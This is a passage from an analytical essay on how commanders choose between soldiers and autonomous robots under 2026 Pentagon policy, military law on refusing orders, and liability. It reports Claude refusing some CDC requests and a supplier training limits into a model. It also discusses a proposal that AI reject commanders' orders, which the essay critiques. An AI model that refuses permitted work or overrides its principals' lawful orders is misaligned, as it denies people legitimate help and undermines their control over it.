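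These entries are predictions based on what each body is responsible for, not a record of real complaints. Complaints after a good outcome would be milder, and often nobody would complain at all. But none of the four outcomes is entirely safe for the commander, who has to choose before knowing which will follow.

Four villagers killed by a robot would probably attract more attention than four soldiers killed at a defended position. Armies are used to losing soldiers this way, and investigators might treat their deaths as an ordinary part of war, but the villagers' deaths would make news around the world. A commander who wanted to avoid blame might therefore send soldiers even if the robot had lower expected casualties. Pressure from above to use machines could correct that bias or overcorrect it.

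### The push for speed

Much of that pressure in 2026 came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. On 9 January he sent an AI strategy to the Pentagon's senior leaders and to the heads of the combatant commands. In the memo, which the Department of War (2026) issued under the Pentagon's new secondary name, Hegseth describes military AI as a race. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.)

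The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, but it reserves waivers of its senior review for the deputy secretary. The memo does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether the board could waive any of its other requirements.

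Two instructions in the memo give commanders their own reason to use machines. Officials will review the funding of any exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous capabilities. The Pentagon's AI office must also measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help, and later funding will depend mainly on those measurements. Measuring both is sensible, though use is much easier to measure than usefulness.

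Hegseth also wants the latest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. Testers who ran ten trials a day could complete 300 in that time, a tenth of what they would need to show a failure rate below 0.1%. A weapon that used such a model would still have to go through the directive's tests, so either the testers would have to run many more trials a day or the weapon would have to wait.

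The case for speed is serious because waiting can also kill people. In the earlier worked example, a supply robot prevented an expected 0.04 casualties per run. A unit that makes five runs a day and waits 90 days for its robots would suffer an expected 18 casualties that the robots could have prevented. The records would count these as ordinary losses, so they would not appear in any list of accidents. But the argument for speed depends on whether the machine works. It is strongest for an unarmed supply robot, which the directive does not cover anyway, and weakest for a weapon whose faults testers have not yet had time to find.

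### Making officials explain a refusal

Hegseth's memo of 28 September on counter-drone systems applies the same reasoning to approvals. It treats delay as a risk and requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. In a corrected copy dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

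Like the written reason in the earlier arithmetic, requiring a signed refusal makes a refusal more visible without changing the danger of approving. That may be a good correction if officials had been refusing mainly to protect themselves, but it may also discourage a safety reviewer who has a real but hard-to-prove worry.

The memo limits the danger in several ways. It doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations. Officials may give interim approval only when tests point to low or manageable risk, and they may not count a purchase as a success until operators can use the system lawfully and safely. The same procedure would be harder to defend for robots that shoot at people instead of drones.

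### A command for autonomous warfare

Two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters under a four-star officer. It would have some of the powers of a military service, such as buying equipment. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to establish it by 1 October 2027 and has set up an interim team, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it.

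Hegseth's reason for the new autonomous warfare command was that war is changing faster than the Pentagon can buy equipment. He wants to bring soldiers and engineers together and move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat" would show which systems to expand.

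Combat is a useful test because an enemy who jams and deceives is hard to imitate on a test range. It also gives the commander two jobs, which are to show the Pentagon how the robot performs and to get ammunition to the squad. A trial that teaches engineers a great deal may be a bad way to supply the squad that night. If the robot is armed, the people near it become part of the trial without having agreed to it.

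The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion in 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the earlier $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). Congress may not appropriate the full amount, but an organisation that receives even part of it will need to show that commanders are using what it buys.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, which might not give it. According to Vincent, Project Agincourt's leaders wrote in their memo of 30 November that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A commander might then work with a headquarters that the secretary supports but Congress has declined to create, which is close to the situation Avant describes.

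### Credits for successful missions

Ukraine's credits for successful robot missions also encourage commanders to use machines. Units exchange the credits for more robots, which speeds up procurement, according to the American television station KATC. Robots therefore go to the units that use them well, and no central office has to guess which units those are.

Giving units equal credit for every successful robot mission could also influence which missions a commander chooses. For example, a unit might have one robot and two possible supply runs, each of which would otherwise take two soldiers. On the easy route, the robot succeeds 95% of the time, and each soldier would face a 0.5% risk. On the dangerous route, it succeeds only half the time, but each soldier would face a 10% risk. Using the robot would prevent an average of about 0.01 casualties on the easy route and 0.10 on the dangerous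 one. The unit would still earn nearly twice as much credit by choosing the easy route.

Awarding twice as many credits for the dangerous route would be enough to reverse that preference. Ukrainian commanders also have strong reasons of their own to protect their soldiers. The incentive is documented and could distort their choices, but no published evidence shows them choosing easy runs for the credits.

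### Caution inside the chain of command

At a conference in Tampa in May 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check" on battlefield AI. He expects AI to change how his forces fight, but said that a commander who decides to use lethal violence must be confident that it will stay within the law of armed conflict, and that machines "can't be held accountable". According to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’*, he also wants trials and standards for new technology to remain consistent, and said a human would always be in the loop when forces use violence.

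AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Bradley also said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit. The two remarks are compatible if a person approves each target the software proposes, but not if the software both chooses targets and fires.

When Bradley spoke, four months after Hegseth's AI memo, he did not refuse any order, and he praised AI for making his forces more efficient. In response to his remarks, a Pentagon official told AP that the department wanted AI tools to help troops identify targets and strike them faster. Helen Toner, director of a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, said commanders want both lethal force at scale and fewer mistakes. Her centre found that one Army corps had used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best recent American unit, with 2,000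 fewer people.

Even so, Hegseth's memo and Bradley's speech can leave a special operations team leader with different impressions. Hegseth treats slowness as the greater danger, whereas Bradley puts the commander's confidence first. The team leader has to decide how much confidence is enough and how long it is reasonable to wait for it.

### Friendly fire and foreign bases

On 12 June 2026, a week after the president ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six sets of questions. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

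Gallego considers more than the immediate victims. If an American weapon killed people in a host country, that country's government might restrict American bases or flights. An enemy could bring this about without defeating the weapon, by deceiving it into shooting the wrong people. A weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry might be easier to deceive.

This is plausible, but the letter gives no example of an enemy attempting it. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the threat. The argument also applies to weapons with people in charge, since the Patriot crew who shot down a British aircraft in 2003 decided to fire. Still, a captain at the front can easily miss this risk, because the captain sees four soldiers whom the robot could keep safe tonight but cannot judge how losing an air base would affect the rest of the war.

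A commander does not have to obey a senator's letter, but the letter indicates what Congress will probably ask after an accident. Hegseth's staff can expect the same questions again if there are casualties.

### Fewer people to check the machines

The Government Accountability Office's October review of ten AI projects found staff shortages and unfinished work on the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy. According to KJZZ, the review's director, Alissa Czyz, told reporters that the six responsible-AI principles come from a memo, not a department instruction. Officials on most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles.

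Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the council that is supposed to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said they had run into problems during the gap that more collaboration might have helped with. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

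The Pentagon also has fewer people to test autonomous machines, even though it is asking for far more of them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its independent test office to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere, which may be partly true.

In August 2025 the Pentagon's AI office began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary, with the stated purpose of driving AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The same under secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board and is one of the three officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before development. One person therefore has to speed up AI adoption, remove obstacles to it and help decide whether particular weapons should go ahead. Combining those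 jobs could make decisions faster and better informed, but it also makes the under secretary's review of those weapons less independent.

Representative Don Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, told a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon "doesn't lack in the number of principals" but has too little clarity about who is responsible for what. He was talking about AI policy in general, but a commander would recognise the problem if headquarters were eager to use a robot and the testers had not yet answered a question about it.

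### How much of this reaches the front

Most of these documents put pressure on people in offices. Hegseth addressed his January memo to senior leaders, including the four-star officers who run the combatant commands, and told each of them to appoint someone to lead the integration of AI. These leaders have a documented reason to include machines in exercises, because they could lose money if they don't. The memo gives no such instruction to a captain deciding who carries water tonight. Ukraine's credits do reach fighting units, but they reward robot missions without punishing a commander who sends people.

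The evidence for caution is similarly indirect. Bradley addressed a conference, Gallego wrote to the secretary, and the auditors surveyed people who build AI systems, not commanders who use them. None of these sources describes superiors punishing an officer for leaving a robot behind, or an officer sending an unready weapon because of Hegseth's memos.

Pressure can still travel down a chain of command without appearing in an order. A four-star officer whose exercise budget depends on using machines may ask colonels how often they use them, and the colonels may ask captains. Petraeus's instruction in 2010 suggests that caution had spread through an army in this way, and enthusiasm for machines could spread the same way. This is an inference, though. Better evidence would come from comparing units whose superiors count robot missions with similar units whose superiors don't. Researchers would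 need to know how often each kind of unit sent robots on routes where people were more likely to succeed, and people where a robot would have been good enough.

### When a supplier sets a limit

Suppliers can also try to restrict what commanders do. A dispute began in autumn 2025 when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

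Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they might prove critical to national defence but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. Hegseth cared about control, and at a meeting on 24 February 2026 he called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He has a point, because the company is unelected and a commander in battle cannot wait for its permission.

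In this case, though, the company had no way to stop an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon. The limit therefore concerned what commanders might do later, and no known operation depended on removing it.

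Limits that a company trains into a model are more troubling for a commander than limits written into a contract. If a contract forbids some use, the software still works and the lawyers can argue about it afterwards. If the model refuses, the commander may discover the limit in the middle of an operation. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military mostly used a separate version with fewer restrictions, so these refusals don't establish that a model would refuse in combat.

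### What the courts have decided

After Anthropic refused Hegseth's final terms, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company did not fit the definition in the statute before the court.

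On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other statute. That statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

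The California ruling does not cancel the Washington one, so the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

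Seventeen former national security officials have asked the court to reconsider. They argue that no company can set safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote in support of one side, and the Pentagon can reasonably answer that its own testers and lawyers should set the limits. But the department is cutting its test staff, which makes that answer less reassuring. If suppliers stopped setting limits, commanders would have one less body to satisfy, but they might also lose a warning from the people who know best how a model fails.

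### What the machine records

A robot can also make it easier for headquarters to watch the commander. It may record video, its route and every instruction from its operator, and headquarters can look at all of it, sometimes while the robot is still moving. Two soldiers who walk to the same forward position leave little record beyond a radio message and their own memories.

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a more intrusive case. They begin with the My Lai massacre of 1968, when American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed to stop them. Their hypothetical drone watches a similar attack and warns the soldiers that the people below are civilians. Probasco and Jang call the drone a coach if the local commander can ignore the warning, and an enforcer if it threatens to shoot soldiers who disobey. A third kind of drone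 falls between these: it lets the commander ignore the warning but records that decision and reports it to headquarters.

No army has such a drone, but Probasco and Jang place it in a longer history in which radios on warships, and then live video of combat, have steadily reduced the independence of local units. P. W. Singer's essay *Tactical Generals* (2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching live video from a Predator and personally decided what size of bomb to drop. The general had a clearer view than most headquarters ever do, but only from one camera.

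Records are useful. A log could have shown investigators which mode a Patriot battery was in when its launchers became ready to fire. Commanders may need the log to prove they decided carefully when the outcome was bad, and those who ignored a clear warning about civilians should have to explain why. The Senate's defence bill would require recording for autonomous weapons.

A log leaves out much of what the commander knew. It may show that a robot with an 80% success rate was available when two soldiers went out on foot, but not that the voice on the radio sounded worse each time or that the last robot had sunk in the same mud. Someone who reviews the log the next morning also knows how the trip ended, which makes a reasonable risk look careless if it failed.

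Recording machines more closely than soldiers could also discourage commanders from using machines. In Feaver's terms, the machine's log raises the chance that an overseer will find a mistake, but only when the commander chooses the machine. A commander who worries about being second-guessed may send two soldiers instead because nobody will be able to replay their journey. Headquarters could reduce that temptation by asking for the same short explanation whichever choice the commander makes, even when everyone returns.

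## What a commander can do when the demands conflict

A captain whose colonel wants a robot sent tonight, and whose testers want another week, still has to do something tonight. The six steps below are not official doctrine, but they rely mostly on rules that armies already have:

1. Rank the demands by how binding they are.
2. Check whether they really exclude each other.
3. Narrow the task so that it satisfies both.
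4. Take any remaining conflict to someone with the authority to settle it.
5. Record the reasons at the time.
6. Refuse anything clearly unlawful.

Refusal is the last step because the earlier ones usually make it unnecessary. But a commander who is ordered to shoot prisoners should skip the earlier steps and refuse at once.

### Which demands are binding

| Demand | Example | How far it binds the commander |
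|---|---|---|
| Law | Do not attack civilians | No superior can order otherwise |
| Lawful order | Send the robot tonight | Disobeying is an offence |
| Standing policy | No passengers until tests are complete | Until someone with authority changes or waives it |
| Guidance | Treat delay as a risk | It should influence the choice but does not settle it |
| Legislator's question | How will you prevent friendly fire? | Only if superiors order a reply |
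| Supplier's contract term | No use in autonomous weapons | Only if the army has made it an order or policy |

Whether an order outranks a policy depends on who issued each. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reproduces the American rule that a general regulation is lawful unless it conflicts with the Constitution, federal law or a lawful order from a superior, or exceeds its issuer's authority. A colonel therefore cannot cancel one of the defense secretary's rules unless the secretary has delegated that power.

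A truck accident shows what can happen when a soldier overrides a superior's safety rule. In July 1982 an American private was driving an army truck in Germany when he noticed the brakes were failing. The platoon leader had told drivers to pull over if a vehicle had mechanical trouble, but by the private's account, a more senior soldier riding beside him told him to keep going. He drove five miles through a busy area before the brakes gave out on a hill. Both men jumped, and the truck hit a car and killed two people.

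In *United States v. Cherry* (1986), the private argued that he had followed orders, but the United States Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction for involuntary manslaughter. The judges doubted that the passenger had given an order. Even if he had, they thought the order "appears to be patently illegal", because it contradicted the platoon leader's instruction without a military emergency to justify it.

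Commanders can easily mistake guidance for an order. Under American rules, an order must tell someone to do or not do a specific thing, and courts might not enforce regulations that offer only general advice. Hegseth's sentence about the risks of moving too slowly reads like guidance, although his memo also gives senior leaders specific instructions. A captain who skips a required test because of that sentence is not acting on an order.

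A drawback of ranking demands by how binding they are is that the least binding one may contain the most important fact. For example, a tester's warning that a robot cannot tell a rifle from a crutch is not binding, but it may make an order to use the robot unlawful.

### Whether the demands exclude each other

Many apparent conflicts are differences of emphasis, as with "use more machines" and "be careful." The commander can check whether two demands really conflict by restating each as an action with a deadline, since "send it tonight" is clearly incompatible with "do not send it before Friday." If the colonel wants a robot at the front by Friday and the testers want 14 more runs, a unit that can do four runs a night from Monday will finish on Thursday, meeting both demands.

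Commanders may reinterpret an order until it allows what they already wanted to do. The best protection against this is to ask the person who gave the order. *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) quotes American Army doctrine at length. The doctrine tells soldiers who doubt an order to find out its purpose, if necessary by asking whoever issued it.

### Narrowing the task

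If the demands conflict, giving the robot a more limited task may satisfy both. The commander can remove its gun, have an operator steer it, limit it to one street or one hour, or have someone ready to stop it. Each restriction addresses a particular objection. For example, Directive 3000.09 no longer covers the robot once its gun is removed.

Brian Michelson, a retired American army officer, suggests in The Strategy Bridge that armed robots use three settings borrowed from air defence. On "weapons hold" the robot fires only when fired upon. On "weapons tight" it fires only at targets it has positively identified as enemy, and on "weapons free" it fires at anything it has not identified as friendly. A commander could then choose a setting to suit the place.

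Restrictions can also create new problems. An operator who has only supervised a self-driving robot may steer it badly, and the restricted version may be untested. A person ready to stop the machine adds little safety without enough time and information to judge when to stop it, as the Patriot crews found in 2003. Letting the robot travel only halfway to the squad satisfies the testers but does not get water to the soldiers.

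### Finding someone who can settle it

If narrowing the task doesn't resolve the conflict, the commander needs a decision from someone with authority over both demands. When two superiors disagree, that is usually the superior they share. When an order conflicts with a policy, it is whoever can waive the policy. Only the deputy secretary can waive the Pentagon's senior review, so a colonel can't do it by offering to "take responsibility" for skipping it.

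The request should allow a quick answer. It should state the choice, the main risk on each side, when the commander needs a reply and what the commander will do if none comes. The commander must already have permission to take that default action. Otherwise, an officer could treat any unanswered message as a waiver.

### Recording the reasons

A short note written before the outcome is known is more useful than a long account written afterwards. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British case study for developers of military AI, recommends that software advising commanders should point out uncertainties, quantify risks and offer alternatives. The commander's note could do the same: "Nine clean runs, none under jamming. Two soldiers on foot would face about a 10% risk each. Asked brigade at 02:05."

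Writing this takes a minute or two. A commander has time for that before a five-hour supply run, but not while an enemy drone is approaching. In an emergency, the commander can state the reasons over a recorded radio channel, or write them down immediately afterwards and mark the note as written after the event.

### When soldiers may refuse

American soldiers may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Anyone who refuses an order risks a military judge finding that it was lawful, and the maximum penalty in wartime for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is death.

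A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence, unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. That defence failed for William Calley, an American lieutenant convicted over the My Lai massacre. War on the Rocks recounts the court's view that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that slaughtering defenceless civilians was illegal.

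Most doubtful orders are much less obvious. Maurer points out that American military law does not define an "unlawful order" and has no separate offence of obeying one. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, but does not expect them to screen every order for legal problems. Army doctrine tells soldiers with a complex question to seek legal advice, or to use their best judgement if there is no time. (In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, which may make some officers wonder how frank that advice will be.)

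Maurer wants Congress to define unlawful orders and to punish people who give or obey them. That would make the duty clearer, but his draft also counts an order as unlawful if it is not "clear, specific, and narrowly drawn" to achieve a valid military purpose. Orders given under fire often meet none of these standards, and a soldier should not be prosecuted for obeying a vague one.

In Germany, by contrast, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten* (1956), which sets out soldiers' rights and duties, allows superiors to give orders only for official purposes and within international law, statutes and service regulations. But soldiers must still obey some orders that break those limits. *Befehl und Gehorsam*, a set of training slides from the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces), sorts orders into those that soldiers must obey, need not obey and must not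 obey.

| The order | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would clearly be a crime | Must refuse | Must refuse |
| Violates human dignity but is not a crime | No separate right to refuse | May refuse |
| Only breaks a service regulation | May be unlawful if a higher authority made the regulation | Must obey, then complain |
| Offends the soldier's conscience | Must obey if otherwise lawful | May sometimes refuse |

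A German officer who refused on grounds of conscience to work on targeting software might have a defence that an American officer would lack. A German major refused to work on military software because it might support the Iraq war. A lower court demoted him to captain, but the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005. According to Schultz's *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, the judges asked whether his decision of conscience was serious and absolutely binding on him, not whether it was correct. In 2006 an American lieutenant, Ehren Watada, refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war was illegal. American courts would not consider that argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge.

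Grimal and Pollard conclude in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that Germany gives soldiers much wider grounds for refusing orders. They are right about dignity and conscience, but the German rule on service regulations seems stricter than the American one. They also suggest that a German soldier may consider whether a mission has a reasonable chance of success, which goes further than the wording of the act.

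The German slides also cover the "dangerous order", which might lead to a crime without directly requiring one. For example, a leader tells a driver to go through a red light, which is normally a minor traffic offence but could kill someone. The driver must obey if a crime is only a remote possibility, but the order is not binding if a crime is likely. A similar question arises when a superior wants to use a machine that nobody has fully tested.

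In the United States, even talking about refusal has become politically risky. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, appeared with five other Democratic legislators in a video urging troops not to obey unlawful orders, a duty troops already have under the law. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Can't Punish Mark Kelly for 'Illegal Orders' Video* (2026) reports that Hegseth tried to censure Kelly and reduce his retired rank, but a judge blocked him in February 2026. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) describes a hearing in May at which most of the appeal judges seemed to side with Kelly. One of them noted that the military academies teach the same rule.

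### A wounded soldier and an unfinished test

Imagine a soldier with a leg wound lying three kilometres from his company at two in the morning. The medic beside him thinks he needs to be evacuated within about four hours. Two stretcher-bearers could fetch him, but each would face a 10% risk of becoming a casualty. The company also has a new, unarmed evacuation robot that can drive itself or be steered by an operator. Brigade rules forbid carrying anyone on it until it has completed 14 test runs without a failure, and it has completed nine. The battalion commander tells the captain by radio to use the robot.

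Nothing in the law of war forbids this, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply. The order conflicts with a rule made one level above the officer who gave it, much as in the truck case. But the robot has no known fault, and a bleeding soldier could well count as the kind of emergency the truck case lacked.

The captain asks what the battalion commander wants and learns that he wants the soldier out quickly and does not mind how. Sending the stretcher-bearers would therefore satisfy everyone, but it would also put two more people in danger. The captain therefore has a good reason to keep looking for another way, even though the demands no longer strictly conflict.

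Narrowing the task helps more. An operator can steer the whole way, so nobody has to trust the self-driving software. The brigade rule forbids only passengers, so the robot can leave empty at once. The outward journey takes 50 minutes and serves as a tenth test run, on the route that matters. The stretcher-bearers move up to the last covered position in case they have to go.

The captain now has 50 minutes to get an answer from brigade without delaying the rescue. The message to brigade gives the soldier's condition, the nine clean runs and the risk to the stretcher-bearers. It also serves as most of the record, to which the captain adds whether the wounded soldier agrees to ride on the robot.

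Brigade should probably approve the robot. Nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, but in the earlier worked example, the robot was the better choice on a route this dangerous at failure rates up to 48%. The comparison is rough because the tests involved no jamming and a breakdown would leave the wounded man in the open. If brigade says no, the captain must send the stretcher-bearers, since a cautious decision is still lawful. The stretcher-bearers cannot refuse just because the trip is dangerous. Under Germany's military penal code, the *Wehrstrafgesetz (WStG)*, fear of personal danger is no excuse when a soldier's duty is to face it.

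The hardest case is when the robot arrives before brigade has answered. A German captain would probably have to follow the battalion commander's order, because the order breaks only a service regulation and probably does not involve a crime. An American captain's position is less clear, but loading the soldier still seems the better choice, because the rule exists to protect passengers and this passenger is in more danger where he is. The captain should then report having broken the rule, and not claim that brigade's silence was permission.

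### An armed robot and an unknown house

In another invented case, someone fired from a house an hour ago, and nobody knows who is inside. A supply convoy has to pass the house at dawn. The battalion commander orders a captain to send in an armed robot that selects and shoots its own targets. Senior officials have approved the robot for trenches on an empty front.

The law comes first here. Grimal and Pollard find that German doctrine states the duty to verify targets more strictly than American doctrine, which calls for reasonable precautions. But if the company has a small scouting robot, using it to look inside the house would be both feasible and reasonable. The order also breaks policy, because the approval for trenches does not cover a house.

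The battalion commander may not have meant the robot to shoot whoever it finds. The Law of War Manual tells troops not to read an order as implicitly authorising a violation. The captain should therefore ask the purpose of the order, which is probably to get the convoy through safely.

The company can do that by sending the scouting robot first, calling on the occupants to come out, or moving the convoy to another road. If fighters are inside, an operator can steer an armed robot and decide on every shot, provided the army has approved the robot for that mode. Michelson's "weapons free" setting would be indefensible here, because it would let the robot shoot any resident it did not identify as friendly. Even "weapons hold" is less safe than it sounds, because the software would have to identify which person in a dark room had fired.

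The battalion commander can approve any of these plans, but cannot extend the robot's approval to houses. The deputy secretary could waive the senior review, but not before dawn, and nobody can waive the duty to spare civilians. The captain's record should include the order, the lack of information about the occupants and the alternatives offered.

Suppose the battalion commander still insists that the robot go in alone and choose its own targets. An order to kill everyone in the house would be clearly unlawful. This order is a little less clear-cut, because the house may contain only fighters and the software may recognise civilians well. But the captain knows that nobody has checked, that a check is possible and that the robot isn't approved for the task. The captain should therefore refuse to let the robot choose targets there but offer to send the scouting robot immediately, so that the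 battalion commander still has a way to protect the convoy.

Grimal and Pollard propose that future AI should check commanders' orders and reject mistaken ones, since it would feel neither fear nor anger. But suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the software rejects 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. About ten of every eleven rejections would then be mistakes. Software that warned the captain and explained why the order might be unlawful would be more useful than software that rejected it.

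### How the procedure fails

Sometimes the demands come from two governments, and no officer has authority over both. An American captain, for example, may be supporting an allied battalion whose government requires a person to approve every shot. If American orders allow it, the captain can still follow the stricter rule wherever the two forces work together. If they don't, the allies may withdraw, and the captain cannot prevent that.

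Asking for a decision can also take longer than the emergency allows. If a request passes through four headquarters and each takes 20 minutes, the answer arrives after 80 minutes, half an hour after the evacuation robot reached the wounded soldier. Brigade could avoid this delay by authorizing company commanders in advance to use the robot to carry a casualty after eight clean runs, provided an operator steers it and the route is very dangerous on foot.

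Record-keeping can become a way for officers to protect themselves. An officer who lists everything that might go wrong with the robot, then sends the file upward "for decision", has shifted the blame without helping anyone decide. A useful record also includes a recommendation and an estimate of how much waiting would harm the wounded soldier.

The most harmful failure may be routinely refusing to use robots out of caution. If using a robot would prevent an expected 0.15 casualties per evacuation, a brigade that refuses to use robots for 50 evacuations can expect seven or eight more people to be killed or wounded. Like the losses caused by slow approvals, these casualties will not appear in any accident report, so the brigade should also review a sample of the trips soldiers made when a robot was available.

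### Senior approval or the officer on the spot

Michelson warns that too much central control can paralyse an army in a crisis and waste brief opportunities, while too little can make it behave like a mob. No sensible army would let a lieutenant decide to use nuclear weapons, and none would ask the president to approve each rifle shot.

Senior officers can see things that a captain cannot, such as friendly aircraft overhead, results from other units' tests and the value of an air base in a nearby country. They can also consult lawyers and engineers. But they may not know that the path has flooded or that the wounded soldier is getting worse. The captain knows these things, but also knows the wounded soldier personally, and so may be too willing to risk using a machine that could hurt someone else.

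American doctrine generally favours the officer on the spot. Under "mission command", superiors explain what they want to achieve and leave subordinates to decide how. In a paper published by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), security specialist Robert Bunker objects that this doctrine was written for people. He wants a full review of how it would apply to armed robots. Michelson is more confident that existing doctrine can be adapted.

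Bunker's objection is a strong argument against trusting the machine but a much weaker one against trusting the captain. A captain who knows the aim is to protect a convoy can work out that killing a family in a house would defeat that aim. Software may not make that inference unless someone has built and tested it to do so. An army can therefore give captains more freedom to choose between soldiers and robots without giving the robots more freedom to choose targets.

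Senior officials are better placed than captains to decide which machines may select targets and in what surroundings, because those decisions need thousands of trials and can be made months ahead. Captains are better placed to decide whether to send an approved machine on a given night, and they should be able to stop any machine immediately without asking permission. But a captain who wants to ban robots from a route for a month should have to explain why, because soldiers will be making those trips instead.

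## Who answers when the choice goes wrong

Suppose a captain sends two soldiers on foot to supply a forward position, and a drone kills one of them while a working robot stands unused at company headquarters. Another time, the captain sends an armed robot, and it kills a farmer. Both families will want to know who is to blame, but the law treats the two deaths very differently.

### A soldier dies and a robot was available

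The closest British precedent is the UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), which concerned equipment that soldiers in Iraq did not have. Some of the claims arose after British tanks fired on another British tank, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and seriously injuring two other soldiers. The claimants argued that the ministry should have fitted the tanks with devices to identify friendly forces and trained crews better to recognise them. Relatives of Privates Phillip Hewett and Lee Ellis brought the other claims. Roadside bombs had killed both men in Snatch Land Rovers, and the relatives argued that the army should have provided better protection. Another soldier had died in similar circumstances seven weeks before Hewett.

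The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims without a trial. It relied partly on combat immunity, the rule that nobody can sue for negligence over what members of the armed forces do in active operations against an enemy. Four of the seven judges refused. They held that the immunity does not cover earlier decisions about training and equipment, when "there is time to think things through". They also allowed the Land Rover claims to go ahead under the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The claimants could therefore try to prove that the ministry was at fault, which the court had not decided.

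The ruling gives commanders strong protection. The claims were against the ministry, and the UK Supreme Court said that judges should be very slow to question commanders' decisions on the ground and should usually leave political choices about military spending to politicians. Claims have the best chance in what the court called the "middle ground" between high policy and contact with the enemy.

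If the government had decided to buy ships instead of ground robots, the dead soldier's family would probably lose their lawsuit. They would have a better case if the army had bought robots and left them in a depot for months after similar deaths, or sent them to the front without training anyone to operate them. But if the captain had a robot and, under threat from enemy drones, chose to send soldiers instead, combat immunity would probably apply. A British court is therefore least likely to examine the captain's choice.

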